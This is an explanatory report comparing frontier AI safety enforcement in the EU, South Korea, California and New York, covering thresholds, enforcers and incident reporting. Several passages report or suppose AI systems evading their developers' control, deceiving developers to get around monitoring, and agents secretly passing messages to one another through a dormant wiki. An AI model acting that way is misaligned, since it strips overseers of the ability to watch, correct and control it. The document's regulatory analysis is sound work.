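# Who Enforces Frontier AI Safety Rules: The EU, South Korea, California and New York Compared

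## The laws, the developers they bind and the bodies in charge

Frontier AI safety rules are legal duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union, South Korea, California and New York have each enacted such rules. The duties are broadly similar, requiring developers to study a model's dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents to the authorities, but each jurisdiction has given enforcement to different bodies. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's rules, and the science ministry enforces South Korea's. California divides the job between its attorney general (the state's chief legal officer) and the agency that handles emergencies such as wildfires and earthquakes. New York divides it between its own attorney general and a new office inside the department that regulates banks and insurers.

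### What a frontier model is, and why its maker has duties

"Frontier model" is a loose term for the most capable AI models at a given time. All of them are foundation models, which learn from very broad data and can do a wide range of tasks, from drafting a contract to finding a flaw in software. Their developers include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

A company has to know whether a law covers it, and "most capable" is too vague a test. Lawmakers in all four places settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic steps a company's computers perform while the model learns. It is counted in floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications, and the thresholds are 10^25 or 10^26 of them. The larger figure is a hundred million billion billion. Compute is a practical measure because a developer can work it out in advance. The California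 Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) directs a state department to favour definitions that a company can apply before training starts and that outsiders can verify. But compute measures effort rather than danger, and the same lawmakers concede that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and call for another law.

Their reasons for acting at all stand in the bill's opening findings. Without careful development, they write, advanced systems could have capabilities that lead to AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, the last meaning that a model acts outside the command of the people who run it. Both state laws put a number on this. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over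 $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few specific things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The legislators also addressed voluntary promises in the findings. The major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but the legislators judged their reporting too uneven to protect the public, so they set a mandatory standard that spares smaller companies. New York's sponsors drew on outside experts. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* cites the International AI Safety Report, the work of a panel of advisers from 30 countries, for much the same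 list of dangers.

Industry was divided over California's SB 53. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection from just before the bill passed, lists Anthropic among the supporters and two technology trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, among the opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce and others would have accepted the bill with changes.

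### Horizontal laws and frontier-only statutes

The EU and South Korea wrote horizontal laws, which cover AI across sectors and uses, including frontier models. The EU's AI Act bans some practices outright, sets requirements for high-risk systems, and obliges companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires labels on AI-generated content and sets special duties for "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, energy and hiring. It also commits the government to supporting research, data centres and small firms in the AI industry.

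California and New York wrote frontier-only statutes, which bind only the developers of the most capable models, so a business that buys an ordinary AI application has no duties under them. An authority under a horizontal law usually has many other AI rules to enforce, while an office under a frontier-only statute has few companies to oversee, though the agency that houses the office may mainly do other work.

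### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the scope article in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A GPAI model is one that can do many kinds of task and that other firms can build into their products. The provider is the company that develops the model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market. GPAI models with systemic risk face stricter rules. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, regardless of the provider's revenue.

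Every GPAI provider must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on its model, maintain a copyright policy and summarise its training data. Providers of models in the systemic-risk tier must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one. They must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect it against cyberattack.

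The GPAI Code of Practice is voluntary and sets out in practical detail how providers can meet these duties. Providers that follow it can cite it as evidence of compliance. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, and those that have not must show compliance by other means.

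The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office, while national market surveillance authorities check most other AI systems. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. In the year between, the AI Office collected information and held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, structured conversations with providers about how they assess and reduce risk. The Commission describes these dialogues as its first tool of choice and expects to continue them, perhaps more intensively, now that it has formal powers to fall back on. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advises technology companies, thinks it is difficult to predict how the Office will use those powers.

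A provider that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 generally has until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance, so one company can have two models on sale under different deadlines. Wilson Sonsini therefore advises providers to assess each model separately.

The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers began, entering into force on 27 July 2026. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that it clarified the AI Office's supervisory role and expanded its powers. The Omnibus also postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but left the August 2026 date for GPAI models unchanged. The Commission can therefore now enforce the frontier rules well before anyone has to meet the high-risk rules, which make up much of the Act.

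### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's act took effect on 22 January 2026 together with its Enforcement Decree, which contains the technical details. The act covers businesses that develop AI and businesses that build it into products or services. It also applies to systems outside the country if they affect Korean users or markets. The law firm Cooley warns that the act's two categories of business do not match the EU's, so a company cannot infer its Korean status from its European one.

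The South Korean act's frontier rules apply to high-performance AI systems trained with at least 10^26 cumulative operations, ten times the European threshold, that also meet other criteria. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide from the US International Trade Administration, says these include the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. Operators of such systems must identify, assess and mitigate risks across the system's life cycle, put a risk management plan and user protection measures in place, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), which enforces the act.

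Many of these companies have their headquarters abroad. The act requires a foreign operator with no office in Korea to appoint a domestic representative once it passes 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in total revenue for the previous year, 10 billion won in AI-service revenue, or an average of a million daily users in Korea. The representative answers the government's inquiries and handles safety reports.

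MSIT's powers date from January 2026, but the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year. During that period, it generally defers investigations and fines unless there is serious social harm, such as a loss of life or a violation of human rights. The ministry calls its approach "minimum regulation".

### California's SB 53

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, succeeds SB 1047, a much broader bill that aimed to prevent catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and convened a group of experts to propose an alternative. SB 53 follows the recommendations the group published in June 2025. The Assembly committee's staff called it a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Late amendments made it lighter by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removing the attorney general's power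 to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology sends the legislature yearly recommendations on the definitions, which only the legislature can change.

The statute has two tiers of developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or has begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

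Large developers have heavier duties. Each must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how it defines dangerous capabilities, tests for them, applies safeguards and secures its models against theft. With each release, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. Developers in both tiers must publish a basic transparency report for each new model and report any critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it.

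The statute's central and unusual requirement is that developers comply with their own frameworks. Each developer writes its own safety standard, which the law makes enforceable, and the state prescribes none. A vague framework is therefore harder to break than a precise one, and much depends on what companies choose to write.

"Critical safety incident" has a narrow meaning. It covers theft of or tampering with model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) that leads to death or injury, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The only kind that does not require harm is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

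These reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), but only the attorney general can sue for penalties. Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It was the first of the four frontier regimes to become enforceable.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but objected in an accompanying memorandum that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and on 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced the core of the act. The new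 text, on the New York State Senate website, adopts California's thresholds, its definition of catastrophic risk and most of its duties, often word for word.

New York's act differs substantially from California's in some respects. A frontier developer in New York must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred, while California allows 15 days. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement that names its main owners, and it must pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The act also creates a permanent office that can write rules, including new reporting requirements. It applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates wholly or partly in New York, with exceptions for academic research at accredited colleges and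 for the state's own computing consortium.

That office is part of the Department of Financial Services (DFS). National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* calls it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. DIGIT receives the reports and writes the rules, while the attorney general sues over the main violations. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated unit to bring these cases on 17 November 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register by that day through a portal the state has already opened.

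The law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a tension between the act and the Trump administration's wish for a single federal AI law instead of a patchwork of state ones. Illinois has added to that patchwork with a similar statute, SB 315. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that SB 315 will take effect at the start of 2027 and will require independent audits, which California and New York do not.

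### The four regimes side by side

| Regime | Threshold for the main frontier duties | Enforcer | Can act from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (horizontal) | GPAI model with systemic risk: presumed above 10^25 operations | European Commission, through the AI Office | 2 August 2026 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (horizontal) | High-performance AI: at least 10^26 operations, plus further criteria | MSIT | 22 January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year |
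| California's SB 53 (frontier-only) | Large frontier developer: above 10^26 operations and over $500 million in revenue | Attorney general; Cal OES receives reports | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (frontier-only) | Large frontier developer: same as California | Attorney general; DIGIT, within DFS | 1 January 2027 |

The thresholds do not all cover the same companies. A start-up with $80 million in revenue that trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and sells it in all four places has the full set of systemic-risk duties in the EU but no frontier duties in South Korea, California or New York. If its next model takes 2 × 10^26 operations, it becomes a frontier developer in California and New York, where it must report incidents but need not publish a framework. It may also come under the Korean rules if it meets the other criteria. The two states treat it as they treat OpenAI only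 once its revenue passes $500 million.

### Technical capacity and independence

A body's ability to oversee a frontier developer depends on its technical capacity and independence as well as its legal powers.

Technical capacity is a body's ability to find out for itself whether a model is dangerous and whether the developer's account of it is true. It has four parts. People means enough staff with time for frontier models. Money means a budget for those staff and the computing needed for tests. Model access means the right and the practical ability to test the model itself instead of relying on the developer's summary of its own tests. Skill means the staff's ability to design such tests and recognise misleading results.

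A body that is strong in some respects may still be limited by a weakness in another. One example is the research centre New York has launched at Binghamton University, which is not an enforcement body. It was set up to test advanced AI, with more than 80 scientists and computing power from a $500 million public-private partnership. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points to a possible gap, since the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, which leaves out unreleased models.

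Independence is a body's freedom to investigate and decide a case on its merits, without direction from politicians, the companies it oversees or foreign governments. Formal independence depends on the legal rules for who appoints and dismisses the body's head, whether a minister can give it instructions, where its money comes from and who takes the final decision. New York's act, for example, requires the new office to report to the Superintendent of Financial Services and large frontier developers to cover its costs. Actual independence is how the body behaves when someone powerful wants a different outcome, such as whether it opens a case against a company that its own government is courting, or keeps one open when a trading partner threatens retaliation.

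A body can be more or less independent in practice than its formal independence suggests. An agency with strong legal guarantees may avoid awkward cases, and an official inside an ordinary ministry may pursue them stubbornly. Unlike formal independence, which is visible when a law passes, actual independence shows only over time, in the cases a body takes up and those it drops.

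## Which authority is responsible for a frontier model

Under the EU's AI Act, one authority supervises the trained model, and another may supervise a product that a different company builds on it. In South Korea, one ministry supervises both. California and New York regulate only the company that trained the model, and each state divides that supervision among several state bodies.

### The Commission's exclusive power over models

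Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" Chapter V, which contains the duties of GPAI providers (activeMind.legal, *Article 88*). The Commission must entrust this work to the AI Office, though it remains free to organise its own departments.

Because the Commission's powers are exclusive, national authorities cannot open a case against a developer they suspect of skipping its risk assessment. They can ask the Commission to use its powers if this is necessary and proportionate to help them with their own tasks, but Article 88 does not oblige the Commission to agree.

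The Commission also has some control over how many models fall into the systemic-risk tier, which is the strictest. A model can enter it by reaching a defined level of capability or because the Commission designates it, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Marcelin, 2026).

### National authorities and the products on their markets

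The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system. The model is the trained component, and the system is the product people use, which adds an interface, instructions and often other software. National authorities supervise most systems.

Article 70 requires each member state to have at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority. The notifying authority approves the organisations that assess certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. The market surveillance authority checks systems already on the market and can demand documents, evaluate products and impose fines. One market surveillance authority in each country is also the single point of contact for the Commission, other governments and the public.

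Article 74 divides oversight by sector. If an AI system is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device or a toy, the body that oversees that product normally oversees the AI in it. Financial supervisors oversee high-risk systems that banks use in their financial services. Governments must assign police, border and court systems to their data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions. A country's general AI authority handles much of the rest.

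*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, includes in that count Greece's recycling agency and the workplace safety division of a regional agency in northern Finland. CMS regrets that enforcement will probably be inconsistent but considers a single regulator impossible, because supervising a bank now requires supervising the AI it uses. That argument is convincing for banks and lifts but much weaker for a general-purpose model, which belongs to no sector.

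Governments have some freedom in how they assign supervision. Spain created a dedicated agency, AESIA. The draft bill that CMS describes would put it in charge of enforcing most of the Act's outright bans, the transparency rules and the first five of the eight groups of high-risk uses in Annex III. AESIA would therefore share supervision with financial, product and data protection regulators. Finland left supervision with its existing sector regulators, so the AI authority may be a workplace inspector for one product and a medicines regulator for another.

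Finland's design is the more common one. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) mapped the authorities of 30 European countries and classed 67% as federated, meaning that they spread the work over sector regulators under a coordinating body. About 27% had concentrated it in one main authority. Sector regulators know their own fields, such as hospitals or lifts, but may have no staff who understand language models. A new agency can bring such staff together but has to learn about each sector.

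### How many countries are ready

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint their authorities, and most missed the deadline. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of the national designations, reported a week before the deadline that the majority were behind schedule, and that many had either not announced a choice or not put it into law. In March 2026, Marcelin found that the Commission's list of single points of contact included only eight of the 27 countries.

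The position had improved only slightly by November 2026. The Commission confirmed that Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Slovakia and Hungary had still not chosen an authority and that ten other countries had made only a preliminary decision, according to an Armenian news report, mitk.am's *ԵՄ երկրները դեռևս չեն կարողանում համաձայնության գալ արհեստական բանականության հարցում* (2026). A Russian report, 72news.ru's *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), attributes the same figures to Politico. That leaves eleven countries with a settled arrangement fifteen months after the deadline.

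Other counts include more countries because they measure something else. CMS writes that every country complied, but its 2,000 authorities include bodies that enforced product rules before the AI Act existed. Cabas Arráiz lists bodies for Austria and Belgium, two of the countries that the Commission says have made no choice. This is partly because the database includes bodies found in national documents but not yet on the Commission's lists. The Austrian entry is an AI service centre, which Clyde & Co's *Preparing for enforcement* (2025) describes as preparation for the Act at a time when Austria had announced no authority. The Commission's count is the better guide to which countries have an authority that can act.

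The European Commission warns in *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* that it may open formal infringement proceedings against any country that designates no authority. Such proceedings can bring a government before the EU's Court of Justice. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, has asked the Commission to open them.

Some of the delay reflects doubt about the design. ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework* reports that the Commission has criticised Estonia for being late. Liisa Pakosta, the Estonian minister responsible, replied that changes were under way but that central oversight at EU level would be best. She said that Estonia and Finland's prime minister were leading efforts on the issue. Estonia may therefore not consider its own widely spread system ideal.

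None of this delays the Commission's power over models. It does affect the products built on them, because a country without an authority has nobody to investigate a suspicious system or alert the AI Office to a fault in the underlying model. EU lawmakers also cited delays in setting up these authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, in the recitals (explanatory opening paragraphs) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus on AI.

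### Article 75 and what the Omnibus moved

Article 75 covers products closely tied to a model. Before the Omnibus, it let the AI Office monitor and supervise a system if the same provider had developed both the system and the GPAI model inside it. The old paragraph, which Osborne Clarke's comparison shows beside the new one, did not make that power exclusive.

The new Article 75(1) makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for supervision and enforcement over such systems. The rule also covers companies in the same undertaking (roughly, the same corporate group), so a developer cannot change its supervisor by selling the chatbot through a subsidiary.

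The Omnibus also gave the AI Office responsibility for AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, these are services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated. The AI Office is now responsible for an AI assistant inside such a social network, even if the network licensed the model from another company.

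Some systems stay with national authorities even when the model's own developer builds them:

- systems related to products under EU safety laws, including medical devices;
- safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply;
- systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide, within limits;
- systems for the administration of justice.

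The recitals justify these exceptions on the ground that such sectors already have specialist supervision. The exception for infrastructure matters most for catastrophic risk. If a frontier developer sold a system for controlling a power grid, a national authority would be responsible for the system and the AI Office for the model inside it, although an accident could involve both.

The AI Office has exclusive power over the provider of a system. That power extends to deployers (the organisations that use the system) only if they belong to the provider's group. A hospital or bank that uses a chatbot therefore remains under national supervision, while the chatbot's maker answers to the AI Office.

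Article 75 and nearby articles connect national authorities and the AI Office in several ways. A national authority that has well-founded reasons to suspect a provider under the AI Office's supervision can send a reasoned request through its single point of contact. The AI Office then has up to four months to state whether it will act or why it will not. That is slow for a dangerous product, but requiring the AI Office to explain a refusal makes inaction harder to hide. The AI Office must also notify the national authority before banning, restricting or withdrawing a system on that country's market.

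Two older provisions remain. One requires a national authority to cooperate with the AI Office on an evaluation if it has sufficient reason to think that a general-purpose system that can be used directly for a high-risk purpose breaks the rules. The other applies when an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because the developer will not release information about the model. The authority can then ask the AI Office to obtain the information, and the AI Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.

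A different part of the Commission enforces the Digital Services Act against large platforms. The recitals allow it and the AI Office to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, so the Commission may hold evidence that the AI Office cannot use. The transfer also adds to the AI Office's workload, on top of supervising models.

### Why the model rules went to Brussels

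The Act's practical reason for this is to make the best use of centralised expertise and synergies at Union level, according to Recital 162, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88* presents alongside the article. Few people can examine a frontier model competently, and 27 national teams would compete with one another and with the developers to hire them.

Another argument draws on the EU's experience with its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which national data protection authorities enforce. In cross-border cases, those authorities cooperate, and the authority of the country where a company has its main European base takes the lead. Marcelin calls this the one-stop shop mechanism. Many large American technology companies have that base in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission became the lead regulator for much of the industry. Privacy campaigners and some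 other authorities complained for years that it was too slow and too lenient.

The WhatsApp case shows how far authorities can differ. The Irish regulator proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million for poor transparency about the use of personal data. Several other national authorities objected, and the case went to the European Data Protection Board, where all of them sit. In 2021 the Board issued a binding decision that required a higher fine, and Ireland fined WhatsApp €225 million.

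Most frontier developers are based outside the EU, and under a GDPR-style rule they could influence who supervised them by choosing where to open a European office. Governments would have a reason to be lenient with a company that brought jobs and tax revenue. A single enforcer removes the choice of supervisor, and a developer can no longer exploit differences between national interpretations of its duties.

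The same case also supplies the best argument against centralisation. The Irish decision was corrected because other authorities could object to it and a board could overrule it. The AI Act has no comparable check on model enforcement. Its European AI Board, with one representative per country, has only advisory and coordinating functions, according to the researchers whom Marcelin cites, and national authorities can only ask the Commission to act. If the Commission is too lenient towards a model developer, no other regulator can raise the fine or open the case. Centralisation prevents uneven enforcement between countries, but it also means that a weak decision by the Commission applies in all 27 member states.

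Lawmakers did not apply the lesson consistently. Marcelin reports that researchers think the Act is still mostly decentralised, which could lead to uneven enforcement. When a national authority restricts an ordinary AI system, other authorities or the Commission can object, and the Commission then decides whether the restriction was justified. CMS hopes this procedure will settle most conflicts but still expects differing interpretations in the first years. The procedure begins only after an authority restricts a system, so it does little about an authority that never opens a case.

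The evidence so far favours central control of models but does not prove that it works. Because many national authorities were not yet in place in August 2026, a fully decentralised regime would have left a large part of the EU unable to enforce anything. But the Commission's enforcement record began only that month, so it is far too short to compare with the GDPR's eight years.

### One ministry in Seoul, several offices in each state

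South Korea avoids most of these boundaries because one ministry, MSIT, enforces the AI Basic Act against both the company that trains a high-performance model and the company that sells a high-impact product built on it. Foreign developers also answer to MSIT under the Act, through a domestic representative. An operator that is unsure whether its product counts as high-impact can ask the ministry to confirm. Other ministries still enforce their own sector laws, so the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety regulates medical devices, including those that contain AI.

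The American states supervise a narrower subject and divide the work among more authorities. In California, SB 53 assigns the work to Cal OES, the attorney general and, in an advisory role, the Department of Technology. It also bars cities and counties from adopting new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so local governments cannot fill gaps the state leaves.

No California agency can designate a model that falls below the thresholds, as the Commission can. The attorney general would have to show in court that a company met the statutory definition, including its compute and, for the heavier duties, its revenue. This protects companies from a regulator that expands its own authority, but the state would need new legislation to cover a dangerous model trained with less compute.

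The weak point in California is the handover between agencies. Cal OES is likely to be the first state body to learn of an incident, but it cannot sue over it. SB 53 allows but does not require it to pass incident reports to other state agencies. Cal OES would probably call the attorney general about a serious case, but a pattern of late or thin reports is easier to overlook because Cal OES sees the pattern and has no power to penalise it.

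In New York, DIGIT likewise hands cases over to the attorney general, but both offices have specialists. The state should also be able to use DIGIT's registration system to see which companies it supervises, whereas California has no such register. It will be unclear whether the two offices work well together until the act takes effect.

### A chatbot and a triage tool on the same model

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and meets South Korea's additional criteria. It sells a chatbot that runs on the model. A separate company that supplies hospital software pays to use the same model in a triage tool, which ranks emergency patients by urgency. Both products are on sale in all four places.

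| Jurisdiction | The model | The developer's chatbot | The supplier's triage tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Office | AI Office | Market surveillance authority in each country of sale |
| South Korea | MSIT | MSIT | MSIT; also the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety if it is a medical device |
| California | Attorney general; Cal OES receives reports | No separate rules in SB 53; the developer's duties for the model still apply | Nobody under SB 53 |
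| New York (from 2027) | Attorney general and DIGIT | No separate rules in the RAISE Act; the developer's duties for the model still apply | Nobody under the RAISE Act |

In the EU, the triage tool's supervisor depends on the country and on the tool's legal status. Emergency patient triage is in the fifth group of high-risk uses in Annex III, so Spain's draft bill would put the tool under AESIA. If the tool also counts as a medical device, as much diagnostic software does, the medical device authority would normally supervise it instead. In Finland that would probably be Fimea, the medicines agency. Because the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, the supplier currently has few AI Act duties for any of these authorities to enforce.

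Ownership can also change which authority is responsible. If the developer bought the supplier, the tool and the model would belong to one undertaking, and the AI Office would take over supervising the tool. But if the tool were a medical device, the national authority would still supervise it under the exception for regulated products.

Suppose the developer updates the model, and the triage tool begins to rank some patients with sepsis as low priority. The national authority can investigate the tool and, once the high-risk rules apply, order the supplier to correct or withdraw it. It cannot enforce the developer's duties for the model. The AI Office can, but those duties, set out in Chapter V, concern documentation, copyright and systemic risk, and a model can meet them all while being bad at recognising sepsis. The national authority can ask the AI Office for information about the model,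 but the Office may find no breach. In that case, the developer would have no duty under the Act to reverse the update, even though both bodies had acted correctly.

A second gap opens if there is no triage tool and a nurse asks the chatbot which patient to see first. The AI Office supervises the chatbot's developer, and the national authority supervises the hospital. The developer can point out that its terms forbid medical use. Under Article 25 of the Act, a hospital that changes a general-purpose system's intended purpose to a high-risk one can become the provider, with a provider's duties, so responsibility may fall on the party that knows least about the model. Article 75, written for this kind of case, requires the two authorities to evaluate the system together but does not assign the lead to either.

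MSIT could trace the sepsis fault from the tool to the model without another regulator's permission. Its grace period would probably not prevent it from acting if patients died, since loss of life is one of the exceptions. The ministry would still have to establish which company had broken which duty, and there is no second AI regulator to press it if it chose to do nothing.

The frontier statutes in California and New York would not apply to the sepsis fault, because a model that gives bad medical advice has not escaped control and the harm falls far short of a catastrophic risk. Patients would have to rely on other laws, such as federal medical device regulation, consumer protection law and negligence law. Frontier-only statutes are designed to leave ordinary product harm to them.

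In a more serious case, the model running inside the triage tool might evade its controls, spread through a hospital network and cause injuries. That would be a critical safety incident, but only the developer would have a duty to report it, and the deadline in each state depends on what the developer knows. The supplier and the hospital would see the damage first, but neither statute requires them to report it because they did not train the model. Cal OES and DIGIT would therefore be sure of a report only after the developer learned of the incident.

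## How enforcers get information from developers

A developer knows far more about its models than any authority does. An authority can wait for the company to report, demand documents, or get information from employees, customers and outside experts. All four regimes rely heavily on companies to report, but they differ in what an authority can do when a company does not report.

### What EU providers must report unprompted

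The AI Office normally first learns of a powerful model from its provider, which must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the 10^25-operation threshold or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the notice can arrive before the model is finished. The notice establishes that the model is large but gives little information about whether it is dangerous, and the provider may use it to argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If a provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model itself, but it must first find out about the model, and outsiders can only estimate how much compute a company has used.

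Companies that signed the Code of Practice also send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each systemic-risk model, covering its risks and the safeguards against them. Companies that have not signed do not routinely send this material, so the Office may have to ask for it.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The Code sets specific deadlines. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says signatories have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Code also allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death. Only signatories have committed to these deadlines, so a company that hasn't signed the Code can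 dispute what "undue" means. The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025.

Regulators receive an incident report only if the provider notices the incident and judges it serious enough to report. In the German wiki case, it was outside researchers who discovered that OpenAI's agents had used a dormant wiki for two months to pass messages to one another. OpenAI later filed a report, but the Commission would not say when, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was prompt. The Act is also not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that providers may have no duty to report some future incidents, even though the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face was reportable.

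### Compliance dialogues

The AI Office has already received early warnings through the technical compliance dialogues it began before it had formal powers. On 31 July 2026, two days before those powers took effect, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about hacking incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. A week earlier, a Commission spokesman had confirmed that OpenAI had notified the Commission of the Hugging Face attack, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*.

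Dialogue suits questions with no settled answer, such as how much testing a new kind of model needs. An engineer can explain a method and immediately hear the Office's doubts about it. But the provider largely controls what it shares, and the public sees no record. The fines for misleading answers apply to formal requests, so a company risks less by being vague in a dialogue.

A company can also be in contact with the Office without submitting the formal document the Act requires. In September 2026 the Commission told Euractiv that it was in contact with OpenAI about a security incident known as RubyGems but had received no formal incident report.

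### The first requests for information

Article 91 lets the Commission send a provider a request for information (RFI). It can ask for technical documentation, training-data summaries, model reports and anything else it needs to check compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the enforcement system, because without reliable information the AI Office cannot tell whether a provider is meeting its duties. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn about fines.

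The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August 2026, most likely on Monday 24 August. That date comes only from Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, but his firm represents GPAI providers and dealt with the AI Office on their behalf. Mondaq gives 29 August, which cannot be right because the requests were already public on 26 August. In an interview published that day in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Borak (2026) reported the requests the same day in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

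One set of questions covered safety and security, and went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies protect their models and buildings, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model. It also asked:

- how much access companies give to outside evaluators;
- how they handle safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

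The Commission sent another set, on copyright and training data, to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Mondaq explains that the summaries should help authors and other rights holders see whether a company may have trained on their work.

The boundary between the two sets is not clear-cut. Mätzler describes a document titled "Simple request for information", with additional questions under Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models. Borak reports that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests about safety, security and training, but gives no separate numbers for the two sets. Nobody has published how many companies had to answer the safety questions, which are the ones relevant to catastrophic risk.

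The Commission also did not name the recipients. Virkkunen said that some providers received no safety request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them for months. Whether a provider received a request therefore does not show whether the Office was suspicious or satisfied. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office contacted OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 about their agents' hacks, and that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied.

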